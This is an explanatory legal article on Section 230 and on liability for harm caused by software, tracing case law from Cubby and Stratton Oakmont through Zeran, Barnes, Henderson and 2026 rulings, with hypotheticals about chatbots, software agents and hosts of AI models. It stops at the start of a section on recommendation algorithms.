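# Section 230 and liability for harm caused by software: online hosts, AI developers and free speech

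## Three legal questions behind a claim for harm caused by software

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which the United States Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. When a member of a web forum posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the member, but a suit against the forum for carrying the post will normally fail. Section 230 does not bar every suit against a technology company over what appears on a screen, and it is only one of the things a court has to consider when someone claims that software caused them harm. Any such claim raises three questions, each with its own body of law.

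One question is whether ordinary law makes the defendant liable. This is mostly state law, and much of it is older than computers. Under negligence, a defendant pays for harm caused by its failure to take the reasonable care it owed the injured person. Strict product liability makes a seller or maker pay for injury from a defective product even if nobody was careless, though it is hard to determine what counts as a defect in software. Defamation covers false statements that damage a reputation, and libel is its written form. The plaintiff (the person suing) has to prove every element of at least one of these theories.

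One legal question is whether Section 230 bars the claim. A claim that is valid under state law can still fail on this question, because a federal statute overrides conflicting state law.

One question is whether the First Amendment bars the claim. The amendment's guarantee of free speech restricts the government, and American courts treat an order to pay damages for speech as government action. Repealing Section 230 would not remove this protection, because Congress cannot change the Constitution by itself.

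A plaintiff has to get past all three questions, so a defendant needs to win on only one. The first two are separate because a company without Section 230's protection is not automatically liable. Like a newspaper or a toaster maker, it can be sued, but the plaintiff still has to prove the case.

### How the shield came about

Long before the internet, American libel law treated those who passed on other people's words differently depending on how much control they had over the content. According to a Berkeley Technology Law Journal article on *Lunney v. Prodigy*, a libel case of the late 1990s, a publisher such as a newspaper was historically liable regardless of fault. A distributor such as a bookstore or library was liable only if it knew, or should have known, that the material was defamatory. Telephone and telegraph companies had even more protection and were liable for a message only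 if they knew that the sender had no legal privilege to send it.

The lighter rule for booksellers had a constitutional reason. If booksellers were legally responsible for every book they sold, they would have to read them all or stock fewer. The Supreme Court relied on that reasoning in *Smith v. California*, a 1959 obscenity case, and in 1991 a federal judge in New York applied it to an online service.

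In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the makers of a product called Skuttlebut sued CompuServe, an early online service with more than 150 special-interest forums. They sued over several remarks in Rumorville, a rival daily newsletter about people in broadcasting, including a description of Skuttlebut as a "new start-up scam". Rumorville was available through CompuServe's journalism forum, which an outside firm ran under contract. That firm had its own contract with Rumorville's publisher. The facts strongly favored CompuServe, which had no contract with the publisher, took no share of its fees and had no chance to read an issue before it went up. For the purposes of its motion, CompuServe did not dispute that the remarks were defamatory and argued only that it was a distributor.

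Judge Leisure agreed. He compared the service to a library or newsstand and held that CompuServe would be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements. CompuServe won without a trial, more than four years before Section 230 existed, under ordinary libel law interpreted in light of the First Amendment. In *The CompuServe Case* (1992), Mike Godwin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, welcomed the ruling as a model for services where users post freely, which he said did not include Prodigy.

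Prodigy, a competitor of CompuServe, sold itself as the family-friendly choice. In October 1994 an unknown user of its Money Talk board accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, and the firm's president of criminal fraud in a share offering. The brokerage sued Prodigy for libel and asked the judge to rule before trial that Prodigy was a publisher. Justice Stuart Ain did so in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a decision of the Supreme Court of New York, which is a trial court. Prodigy had compared itself in the press to a newspaper. It used software to screen postings for offensive language, and its contracted "Board Leaders" enforced its guidelines and could delete messages. Ain accepted that computer bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores and libraries, but he thought Prodigy was different because of its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial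 control".

Ain anticipated the objection that every network would now stop moderating. He answered that customers who wanted a cleaner service would pay enough for it to compensate the network for the added risk. That is hard to believe at Prodigy's scale. Its users posted 60,000 messages a day, which Prodigy told the court was too many to review by hand. The extra revenue would have had to cover the risk of libel in all of them, including those no moderator saw.

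The ruling did not decide whether the posts were false or whether Prodigy owed anything. The two sides settled in October 1995, apparently before the judge had ruled on Prodigy's request to reconsider, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (2007). Anyone running an online service could still infer from the two New York decisions that a service that screened nothing might be treated like a bookseller, while one that removed some bad material risked liability for the rest.

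Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman from California, described both cases to the House of Representatives on 4 August 1995 and said of the Prodigy ruling, "that is backward" (Congressional Record, 1995). He and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, offered an amendment to a large telecommunications bill. Cox said its purposes were to protect services that screen offensive material for their customers and to keep the federal government from regulating content on the internet. The second purpose was directed at the Senate's bill, which would have banned indecent communications online and made the people who originated them criminally liable, as the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that June. The House preferred the Cox-Wyden approach, and only four members voted no, according to the Congressional Record's *Text of Debate and Roll Call Vote from HR 1978* (1995).

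Congress enacted both approaches in February 1996. The next year the Supreme Court struck down the indecency ban in *Reno v. ACLU* and left Section 230 in force.

A defendant without Section 230's protection can still win under ordinary libel law. In *Lunney*, a later libel case against Prodigy, the New York courts ruled for the company under state law without relying on Section 230. The appeals court reasoned, in an opinion reproduced on FindLaw, that the plaintiff's rule, taken to its extreme, would make Xerox liable for a libel copied on one of its leased machines and IBM liable for a libel typed on one of its typewriters. The court required some editorial or participatory role in spreading the statement, and found that Prodigy had none.

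### What the statute provides

Section 230's title in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, still reflects Cox's worry about Prodigy. The section's best-known sentence, subsection (c)(1), is 26 words long: "No provider or user of an interactive computer service shall be treated as the ..." The words up to "treated as" identify who is protected, and the rest set out what the protection covers.

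The word "another" in the enacted version limits the protection to information that someone else provided. The amendment that Cox and Wyden brought to the House floor referred to information provided by "an" information content provider, which, read literally, might have protected a service even for what it wrote itself. The words alone are much less clear about what it means to treat a service "as the publisher", and the courts have had to work it out. The sentence does not require good faith. It also does not mention immunity, although lawyers and judges constantly use that term for it.

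Subsection (c)(2) protects a service or user from liability for voluntarily restricting access, in good faith, to material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even where the Constitution protects that material. It also protects anyone who gives others the technical means to block such material, including the makers of the parental filters that Wyden brought to the House floor.

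Three definitions in subsection (f) determine who is who:

- An interactive computer service is any information service, system or access software provider that gives multiple users access to a computer server. The definition expressly includes services that libraries and schools offer.
- An information content provider is any person or entity responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing information. One company can be both, as a newspaper's website is when it prints its own articles above comments from readers.
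- An access software provider makes software or tools that handle content in certain ways. Congress listed the ways, and they include tools to filter, search, organise or translate content, and to "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" it.

The 1996 drafters were thinking of filters and search tools, but the verb "digest" is now relevant to anyone whose software summarises what other people wrote.

Subsection (e) contains the exceptions, the kinds of law that Section 230 leaves wholly or largely untouched:

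- Federal crimes. Section 230 does not impair the enforcement of any federal criminal statute.
- Intellectual property. The section neither limits nor expands this law, so a copyright owner's claim against a host runs under copyright's own rules.
- Communications privacy. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 and similar state laws apply as they would otherwise.
- Sex trafficking. Congress added this exception in April 2018. It lets victims bring federal civil claims where the underlying conduct amounts to the federal crime of sex trafficking. It also lets states prosecute equivalent offences, and the promotion of prostitution where local law forbids it. The protection for removing material in good faith survives even here.

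Each exception removes a defence, but the claimant must still prove the rest of the case. None of the exceptions mentions negligence, defective products or defamation. Those claims fall under a different paragraph of the same subsection, which lets states enforce laws consistent with Section 230 but bars state-law claims and liability that are inconsistent with it. For most people injured by software, whether Section 230 bars their claim therefore depends on whether the claim would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of someone else's information.

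### How a civil case runs

A civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the alleged facts and the legal theories. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would entitle the plaintiff to a legal remedy. If the case survives, the parties go into discovery, where they hand over documents and question each other's witnesses under oath. Either side may then move for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves no real factual dispute for a trial. CompuServe won at summary judgment. Otherwise the case goes to trial unless the parties settle, and the loser can appeal once there is a final judgment.

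A lawsuit becomes expensive once a motion to dismiss fails. Discovery can then reach a technology company's internal messages, research and safety tests, and the company pays lawyers throughout, so even a defendant that expects to win may prefer to settle. The motion also decides whether the plaintiff gets access to that evidence, most of which the defendant holds at the outset. Section 230 is valuable to defendants at the motion to dismiss because a judge can often apply it by reading the complaint alone.

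Its value depends on what a company can do after losing the motion. The Ninth Circuit settled this for the federal courts of California and other western states in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026). Thousands of plaintiffs, including state governments and school districts, had sued over features of Facebook and Instagram that they said encouraged addictive behaviour in young people. The trial judge ruled that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others proceed. Meta, which owns both platforms, appealed immediately. It argued that Section 230 gave it immunity from suit, meaning a right not to face trial, and that it would lose this right if it could appeal only after a trial.

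On 10 August 2026 the appeals court dismissed the appeal, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability, which a company can still raise effectively after final judgment. Meta's best textual argument came from the paragraph on state law, under which no inconsistent cause of action "may be brought". The judges read that wording as deliberately overlapping with the adjacent ban on liability, and noted that it entered the bill late, among changes that the congressional negotiators called minor. They also pointed to other statutes in which Congress expressly granted immunity from suit, including one that spares defendants the "cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

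A trial judge can still permit an early appeal, but the judge in the Meta litigation had refused to do so for the first group of claims. So a company with a sound Section 230 defence may have to go through discovery and a trial before an appeals court accepts that defence. A company that loses a motion to dismiss can still win the case. The same judge expressed scepticism about the plaintiffs' claims that Meta had failed to warn users, and let them proceed only "for now". Many of the decisions on AI systems so far are similarly provisional. A judge who refuses to dismiss a suit against a chatbot's maker has held that the plaintiff's allegations, if true, could support a claim, but has not decided whether they are true.

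### One piece of advice, five routes

Suppose someone is hospitalized with lung damage after two household cleaners mix and give off a poisonous gas. The victim might have mixed them on the advice of a stranger's post, found by scrolling through a cleaning forum. The forum's software might instead have put that post at the top of the victim's feed, unasked. A search engine might have used an AI system to condense a dozen such posts into one paragraph. A chatbot, asked about stained tiles, might have given the advice as its own answer, with no identifiable post behind it. Or the victim might have read no advice at all, and told a software agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, to get the bathroom clean. The agent then ordered both products and ran the dispenser that released them together.

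## What it means to be treated as the publisher of someone else's information

The victim who mixed two cleaners on the advice of a stranger's forum post has a poor case against the forum. The victim would have to sue the forum for carrying the post, which treats it as the publisher of the stranger's words on almost any reading of Section 230. Suits are harder to classify when the company did something besides carrying the post, for example if it promised to take the post down and forgot, or knew that the same member had poisoned other people and warned nobody. American courts have argued for almost thirty years over whether such suits still treat the company as a publisher. Many start from a test the Ninth Circuit set out in a case about fake profiles on Yahoo.

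### The Barnes test

Cecilia Barnes broke off a relationship in late 2004, and her former boyfriend responded by posting profiles of her on Yahoo. They contained nude photographs taken without her knowledge, an apparent invitation to sex, and the address and phone number of her workplace. Men she did not know began calling and turning up at her office. Barnes mailed Yahoo a copy of her photo ID and a signed request to remove the profiles. She wrote again over the next two months and heard nothing. The day before a local news programme was due to air a report on the profiles, Yahoo's director of communications phoned Barnes and said she would "personally walk the statements over" to the staff who dealt with unauthorised profiles. Barnes heard nothing more for about two months, then sued.

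Judge O'Scannlain (2009), in *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc*, divided subsection (c)(1) into three requirements. It protects a defendant only if:

- the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service;
- the plaintiff's claim seeks to treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker;
- the information came from another information content provider.

Defendants seldom have trouble showing that they provide or use an interactive computer service. The word "use" covers individuals, such as someone who allows comments on a blog. Nobody disputed that Yahoo provided such a service. It was also clear that the information came from someone else, because the former boyfriend wrote the profiles and Yahoo only supplied the means of posting them. The source is harder to establish when a company itself edits, ranks or generates material.

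The dispute was about what it means to treat Yahoo as a publisher. O'Scannlain held that the name of the legal claim does not matter, so a plaintiff cannot escape Section 230 by relabelling defamation as negligence. A court should ask whether the duty that the defendant allegedly broke comes from its status or conduct as a publisher. If it does, Section 230 bars the claim. He described a publisher as someone who reviews material, perhaps edits it, and decides whether to publish or withdraw it.

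Barnes argued that Yahoo had taken on a service and then performed it carelessly, which lawyers call a negligent undertaking. The court rejected this argument. O'Scannlain reasoned that the claim depended on what Yahoo had undertaken to do, which was to remove content, and removing content is a publisher's job. He cited a 1952 California libel case in which someone had written a woman's phone number and remarks about her sexual conduct on the bathroom wall of a bar. The bartender said he would remove the writing when he got around to it, and the California court let a jury decide whether the bar's owner had left it up long enough to have republished it. If failing to remove a libel can count as publishing it, a suit over Yahoo's failure to remove the profiles treats Yahoo as a publisher.

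### Why telling the host makes no difference

Yahoo had known about the profiles for months. Under the old rule for booksellers, a distributor is liable for unlawful material it knows about, so Barnes also argued that she was suing Yahoo as a distributor and that Section 230 mentions only publishers. A court had rejected this argument in another case 12 years earlier.

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unidentified person used an America Online (AOL) bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The advertisement listed "Ken" as the contact, with the Seattle home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran could not change the number because he ran his business from home. He complained to AOL the same day, but more advertisements followed. By 30 April he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes, and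 the next day a radio announcer in Oklahoma City read out the message and urged listeners to phone him. Zeran sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly, refusing to print a retraction and failing to screen for new ones.

In *Zeran v. America Online*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) ruled for AOL, writing for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states. He wrote that defamation law treats everyone who takes part in spreading a statement as a publisher, including distributors, though it holds them to a lighter standard. A service that receives a complaint has to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post, which is a publisher's decision. Wilkinson held that Section 230 bars suits over "a publisher's traditional editorial functions", a phrase courts have quoted ever since. Those functions include choosing what to carry, when to take it down and whether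 to change it.

He also argued that a host that could be liable for leaving a post up, but not for taking it down, would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about, whether or not it was defamatory. People could easily use complaints to silence speech they disliked. A host that screened its boards would also learn of more bad posts and so face more suits. Liability after notice would bring back a version of the problem that the Prodigy ruling had created.

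An early critique, FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, argued that Wilkinson had found a broad free-speech purpose in a law that Congress wrote to encourage screening. In 2020, Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas similarly questioned whether Section 230 protects distributors who know what they are distributing. Wilkinson's account of how hosts would behave was a prediction, since AOL won on the pleadings, before anyone had gathered evidence. It is still plausible, because a host gains little from any single post and could lose a great deal by defending it. The critics' better argument is that Congress knew from the CompuServe and Prodigy cases that courts separated publishers from distributors, yet named only publishers in the statute.

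O'Scannlain reached the same result in *Barnes* without choosing between the two sides. He wrote that the statute does not mention defamation, so the categories of defamation law do not control the meaning of "publisher."

Notice has since regained some importance in the Ninth Circuit. In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), a suit over sexual videos of two underage boys, the court let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that Twitter had made such material too hard to report. The law professor Eric Goldman objected in a post, *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230*, that a reporting tool exists to change the publisher's decisions and so cannot be separate from publishing. He also predicted that every plaintiff would now call the reporting tool deficient, since they all sue over material that stayed up.

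### Three readings of "publisher"

Under both *Zeran* and *Barnes*, a suit for failing to remove a post treats the host as the post's publisher. Neither case settles how to treat a claim that involves a post but does not challenge the decision to carry it. Lawyers and judges have proposed three answers.

The broadest reading would bar any claim that could not exist but for the publication of someone else's material. It favors defendants, because almost everything that goes wrong on a website involves something a user posted. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, came close to adopting it in *Doe v. MySpace* (2008). A 13-year-old girl had told the social network she was 18, met a 19-year-old man through it, and was sexually assaulted by him. Her mother sued MySpace for lacking basic safety measures such as age checks. The court held that this was another way of suing MySpace for publishing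 the messages between the two.

The Ninth Circuit has rejected the but-for test and asks what the alleged duty would make the company do. In *HomeAway v. City of Santa Monica* (2019) it upheld a city ordinance that forbade rental websites to take bookings for unlicensed holiday homes. Without the owners' listings there would be no bookings, but the court said the ordinance required the sites only to check a requested booking against the city's register, not to review or remove listings.

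In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), two Facebook users said that fraudulent advertisements had cheated them and that Meta had sought out the advertisers. To decide whether their claims treated Meta as a publisher, the court asked where each duty came from, since a duty might come from a contract or from some role other than publishing. It also asked what the duty required. If a company could meet it only by monitoring third-party content, Section 230 would bar the claim. The users' contract claims survived, but Section 230 barred their negligence and consumer-protection claims.

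Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, pointed out that *HomeAway* is an awkward source for a rule about monitoring, because a rental site that cannot take bookings for an unlicensed flat will have to find and remove the listing or advertise something nobody can rent. He is right about what sites would do in practice, but the court's distinction depends on what the law requires, and the ordinance would have let a site leave the listing up.

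One rationale for the monitoring rule comes from the choice Prodigy faced in 1995 between policing everything at great cost and policing nothing. EPIC's *Coalition Amicus Brief CA v. Meta* (2025) calls this "the moderator's dilemma" and argues that Section 230 bars only claims that would force a company into it. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, often supports plaintiffs against technology companies. On this view, Section 230 does not bar a claim that a company can satisfy by changing its own conduct, without inspecting what users post.

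The narrowest reading, from *Henderson v. Public Data* (2022), relies on the common law, the rules that judges developed before the statute. Public Data sold background reports compiled from public records. The plaintiffs brought four claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that gives people rights over reports about them. The trial judge found that Section 230 barred all four, according to Justia's *Tyrone Henderson, Sr. v. The Source for Public Data, L.P* (2022). The Fourth Circuit, which had also decided *Zeran*, reversed. Judge Richardson (2022) wrote that Section 230 "is not a license to do whatever one wants online".

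Under Richardson's test, a claim treats the defendant as a publisher only if it bases liability on passing information to third parties and on something improper in the content of that information. A claim over publishing a false and damaging statement meets both conditions. A claim that a company failed to give people a copy of their own file does not, because the company passes nothing to a third party. Neither does a claim that it sold an employer a report without first obtaining the employer's certification, because the sale breaks that rule even if the report is accurate. Two other claims concerned accuracy, including one based on the duty that Morrison Foerster's *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims* describes as following reasonable procedures to make reports as accurate as possible. Those survived instead because the plaintiffs alleged that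 Public Data had replaced the details of criminal charges with its own summaries, so the errors were partly its own work.

Goldman (2022), in *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230*, applied the *Henderson* rule to Zeran's own case. One of Zeran's claims was that AOL had failed to keep the records he needed to identify the prankster. That claim does not depend on the content of the posts, so it might have succeeded under *Henderson*. Goldman takes this as a sign that plaintiffs will be able to redraft their complaints to avoid Section 230. But the rule has limits, since Zeran's main claim, that AOL left defamatory posts up, would still fail.

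*EPIC Traces the Ninth Circuit’s Surprisingly Narrow Section 230 Interpretation* (Iorio and McBrien, 2024) reviews 15 years of change in the court's view of Section 230. That view is still changing. Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026) called the majority opinion and concurrences in the Ninth Circuit's 2026 decision in *Doe v. Meta* "a snapshot of a doctrine in flux".

### A broken promise and a missing warning

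Barnes lost her negligence claim but won on promissory estoppel, a rule of contract law that can make a promise binding when the other person reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. Barnes said she had taken no further action about the profiles because Yahoo had told her it would deal with them.

The two claims were treated differently even though Yahoo had promised to do exactly what it had carelessly undertaken to do. O'Scannlain explained that undertaking to remove a post means already doing the work of removing it, whereas a person can promise something without starting to do it. The duty to keep a promise comes from having shown an intention to be bound, and it would be the same if a doctor or "an overzealous uncle" had made the promise. He added that a company can give up a legal protection by agreement, and that Yahoo had done so if it made an enforceable promise.

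The but-for reading would have defeated Barnes's claim, because without the profiles Yahoo would have had nothing to promise. The claim survives under *Henderson*, because Yahoo's liability depends on what it told her, not on whether the profiles were improper. The claim also fits *Calise* fairly well, because the duty came from a promise that Yahoo could have kept by removing profiles Barnes had already identified.

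O'Scannlain kept the exception narrow. The promise has to be as clear as a contract offer, and neither a general monitoring policy nor an attempt to help one person is enough. A company can also avoid liability by stating that it does not intend to be bound. In *Barnes v. Yahoo Opinion on Remand* (2009), the law firm Proskauer advised website operators not to let employees make promises they cannot keep. Zeran might have benefited from the exception, because an AOL employee had assured him that the first post would come down, but he sued in negligence.

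*Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024) extended the exception. Yolo made an add-on for the messaging app Snapchat that let teenagers receive anonymous messages. It told users that it would ban people who behaved abusively and reveal the identity of harassers. Carson Bride, who was 16, killed himself after receiving a stream of abusive messages, and his family said that Yolo had never acted on its statements or answered their requests for help. The Ninth Circuit let the misrepresentation claims go ahead because they sought to hold Yolo to its statements, but it barred the claims that the app was defectively designed.

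Yolo had argued that *Barnes* created an exception only for contract claims. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Recognizes Section 230 Not a Get Out of Jail Free* welcomed the court's rejection of that reading and its focus on the duty each claim asserts. Techdirt's *In YOLO Ruling, Ninth Circuit Cracks Open Pandora’s Box For Section 230* replied that most earlier attempts to use *Barnes* had failed because they lacked a clear promise like the one Barnes had received. Goldman (2024), in *When It Comes to Section 230*, saw no real difference between suing a site over its moderation and suing it over what it said about its moderation.

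The decision is in tension with *Calise*. Yahoo could keep its promise by removing a few known profiles, but a company that promises to ban every abusive user must monitor what users write to do so. The Ninth Circuit avoided this difficulty by treating the false statement, rather than the lack of moderation, as the wrong.

Getting past Section 230 did not help the plaintiffs much at first. According to *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up*, the trial judge on remand doubted that Yolo's statements were promises or that anyone could justifiably have relied on them. The judge also saw "a serious question" whether they were puffery, meaning vague boasting that customers are legally expected to discount.

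Failure-to-warn claims test the readings differently, because the company may have said nothing. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the plaintiff had posted a profile on Model Mayhem, a networking site for models. Two men found her through the site, lured her to a fake audition, drugged her, raped her and filmed it. She said that Internet Brands, the site's owner, already knew the men were using the site to find victims, and that it had a duty under California law to warn users.

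The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claim. Internet Brands could have put a notice on the site or sent an email without removing or changing any user's post. It had also allegedly learned of the danger from an outside source, so a duty to warn would not have required it to monitor what users wrote. The company argued that the attack could not have happened without the profiles it published. The court answered that publishing is a but-for cause of just about everything such a site does, and that Section 230 does not give a site's owner general immunity. The claim would also survive under *Henderson*, because failing to warn is not spreading improper content. The court did not decide whether California law imposed a duty to warn.

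*MySpace* and *Internet Brands* both involved a sexual assault by someone the victim had met through a website, and the results differ partly because the plaintiffs asked the companies to do different things. The *Internet Brands* plaintiff wanted a warning about a specific danger, two known predators. A claim that a company should have warned that strangers online may be dangerous, or that anonymous users may be cruel, is much closer to a complaint about what users post. Section 230 barred Yolo's users from suing over the lack of such a general warning.

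### When the information is a program

All of these cases involved words and pictures that people read or looked at, but much of what people post online is software, which can do harm without anyone reading it. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a case about such software early on. John Green was in an AOL chat room when another user sent him a "punter", a hacker's program meant to disrupt someone else's computer. It froze his machine. He said he had lost five hours and about $400, and that AOL had done nothing effective about the sender.

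Green argued that "information" means the communication of knowledge and does not cover an unseen signal that halts a computer. In *Green v. America Online*, Judge Rosenn (2003) disagreed. Dictionary definitions of "information" include "signal", and the court thought Green's narrow meaning would defeat the purpose of Section 230. The suit over AOL's failure to stop the program was therefore, like *Zeran*, a suit over failing to screen content. Green's contract claim also failed because, unlike in *Barnes*, the company had made no promise. AOL's member agreement disclaimed responsibility for what others sent and for any delay in removing it.

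The ruling is weak support for a rule about all software, because the court dealt with the meaning of "information" in a single paragraph and Green had no lawyer. The Third Circuit has since cast doubt on the decision over a different issue. In a 2024 ruling on TikTok's recommendations (reproduced by the law firm Rieders Travis), the court conceded that its holding "may be in tension with" *Green*.

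App stores raise the same question. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reported that in late September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over fake cryptocurrency apps in the Google Play store. "Pig butchering" is a fraud in which the scammer builds up a victim's trust before taking the money. The plaintiffs also claimed that Google had falsely advertised the store as safe, but the judge held that Section 230 barred those claims too. This is hard to reconcile with *Yolo*, where claims over a company's own statements survived. One possible distinction is that Yolo described specific steps it would take against abusive users, while a statement that a store is safe is a general claim about everything in it. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, so they can try again with more specific claims.

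Victims of fake wallet apps have brought similar suits against Apple. Orrick's *District Court says tech company not liable for app in crypto theft* (2022) describes one that a judge dismissed, over an app that posed as a digital wallet and sent users' account information to hackers. In October 2026 Apple asked a California court to dismiss another, which accuses it of failing to warn customers about such apps. According to Law360's *Apple Wants Fake Crypto Wallet Apps Suit Tossed*, Apple says the suit seeks to hold it responsible for criminals' conduct. *Internet Brands* is those plaintiffs' best precedent, provided they can show that Apple knew particular apps were fraudulent, not merely that some apps in its store probably were.

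Apple and Google have had less success with Section 230 where they processed payments. In a suit over casino-style games, players say that the two companies and Meta profited from illegal gambling apps by taking commissions of roughly 30 percent. In September 2025 Judge Edward Davila refused to apply Section 230, holding that processing payments was not publishing. He let most of the state consumer-protection claims proceed, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Apple denied Section 230 immunity in US casino app litigation* (2025). Google (2026) argued on appeal that distributing content for pay is publishing and that a payment system is a neutral tool. Iorio, McBrien and Davis supported the players in *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (July 2026). If Google is right, any host could take a share of illegal sales and rely on Section 230 because the product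 was someone else's.

Sites that host AI models, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, are in a similar position. Their users upload models they have trained or altered. A model is largely a file of numbers, called weights, which a program loads to produce text or images. Suppose someone uploads a model altered to give instructions for poisoning people, a visitor downloads it, and someone is hurt. A suit claiming that the site should have screened the file or removed it after a complaint would look much like Green's suit against AOL. Someone else supplied the file, and weights fit the word "information" at least as well as a signal that freezes a computer does. Under *Zeran*, warning the site about the model would not change the result.

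The comparison weakens once the site does more than store the file. Many such sites also run uploaded models on their own computers, sometimes for a fee, and a plaintiff could argue, as in the casino cases, that selling this service is not publishing. The site's computers would also have produced the harmful text, which the uploader never wrote, and this raises the separate question of who provided it. A site that promises to scan every upload for dangerous models could face a claim like the one against Yolo. None of the rulings described here involved an AI model, so they offer arguments for both sides without settling the point.

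### Whether a company can appeal before trial

A host with a good argument under any of these readings also wants to know how early it can win. When the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal in August 2026, treating Section 230 as a defence to liability and not as immunity from suit, it was applying the collateral order doctrine. This exception to the rule that appeals wait for a final judgment comes from a 1949 Supreme Court case, *Cohen v. Beneficial Industrial Loan Corp.* An order qualifies only if it:

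- conclusively settles the disputed question;
- resolves an important issue completely separate from the merits of the case;
- would be effectively unreviewable after a final judgment.

An order that fails any of these requirements must wait, and the judges found that Meta's failed all of them.

The judges spent most of the opinion on whether an appeal after trial would come too late. Under Supreme Court precedent, a right not to be tried normally needs an explicit guarantee in a statute or the Constitution, and Meta pointed to no constitutional interest. The judges also relied on the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. Immunity from suit applies whether or not the defendant obeyed the law, while a defence on the merits is a reason why the defendant's conduct was lawful. The judges treated Section 230 as a defence on the merits because it makes publishing what others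 provide lawful. An appeals court can uphold that kind of defence after trial by reversing the judgment.

The trial judge's ruling was not conclusive either, since she had said she was willing to revisit Section 230 later in the case. The issue was also not separate from the merits. Under *Barnes* and *Calise*, a court applying Section 230 has to ask whether the duty behind each claim would treat the company as a publisher or make it monitor third-party content, and it cannot answer that without the facts that the plaintiffs allege.

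The Tenth Circuit had decided the question the same way in *General Steel v. Chumley* (2016), a dispute between rival sellers of steel buildings. It reasoned that Section 230 does not explicitly protect companies from trial, and that the law usually reserves immunity from suit for government officials. The Ninth Circuit agreed. EPIC, which had supported the plaintiffs, noted that companies have now lost in both federal appeals courts to address the point.

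Defenders of Section 230 sharply criticized the decision. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), and Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, both objected to the court's treatment of the words "no cause of action may be brought", which they think must add something to the ban on liability. The judges had suggested that the two phrases might have separate meanings, with "cause of action" covering suits that seek an injunction instead of money and "liability" covering orders from state agencies.

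The judges had also relied on congressional negotiators having added those words late, among minor changes. Masnick answered by citing Jeff Kosseff, the author of a book about Section 230, whose research indicates that the negotiators added the sentence deliberately, to make clear that the law would block private lawsuits as well as federal regulation. That undermines the suggestion that the sentence was an afterthought, but it does not show that Congress wanted to let companies appeal before trial, because a law can defeat a lawsuit without giving the defendant an early appeal.

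The critics find more support in precedent. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit wrote that Section 230 must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles" as well as from liability. The EFF faulted the 2026 panel for not discussing that passage. Techdirt also quoted *Nemet v. ConsumerAffairs*, in which the Fourth Circuit compared Section 230 to the immunity of government officials, which a defendant loses if a case wrongly goes to trial. The collateral order doctrine rests on the same reasoning. But the *Roommates* passage was about how judges should resolve close cases, and *Nemet* affirmed a dismissal that the defendant had already won. Masnick conceded that none of the decisions he cited, including these two, had squarely held that a company may appeal at once.

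His objection about cost is harder to answer. More than 3,000 suits against Meta and other social media companies can now go forward before an appeals court rules on the defence. Roommates.com lost Section 230's protection for part of its site and litigated for four more years before winning on other grounds. The EFF worries that small hosts may delete lawful posts because they cannot afford years in court. An appeal after trial did work for the gossip site in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), where the Sixth Circuit threw out a $338,000 jury verdict under Section 230, but the site had to pay for the trial first.

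Judges can still dismiss suits at the start after the ruling, and early dismissal matters more to most hosts than a right to appeal. The Ninth Circuit came closer to ending early dismissal under Section 230 in 2009. According to Public Citizen's *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc*, the court remarked in the first version of its *Barnes* opinion that a defendant could not raise Section 230 in a motion to dismiss, and several civil liberties groups filed a brief in protest. The amended opinion omits the remark. The judge in the Google Play case dismissed the claims against Google under Section 230 about seven weeks after the Meta decision. According to Particle.news' *Judge Lets Social Casino Lawsuits Against Apple, Google, Meta Proceed*, Davila gave the companies in the casino litigation permission to appeal immediately, which the judge in the addiction cases had refused.

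## Whether recommending a post makes it the platform's own speech

The victim who mixed two cleaners may never have searched for the advice. A stranger wrote the post, but the forum's software put it at the top of the victim's feed. A suit over the post itself would fail under *Zeran*, but a suit over the choice to show it looks more promising, because the company made that choice, not the stranger, using software it had designed to keep people reading. Most large platforms face the same argument, since they fill users' feeds with a recommendation algorithm, a program that predicts what will interest each user and ranks posts accordingly.

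Most courts have rejected the argument, on the ground that selecting and arranging material is part of publishing it.

### Arranging other people's posts as publishing

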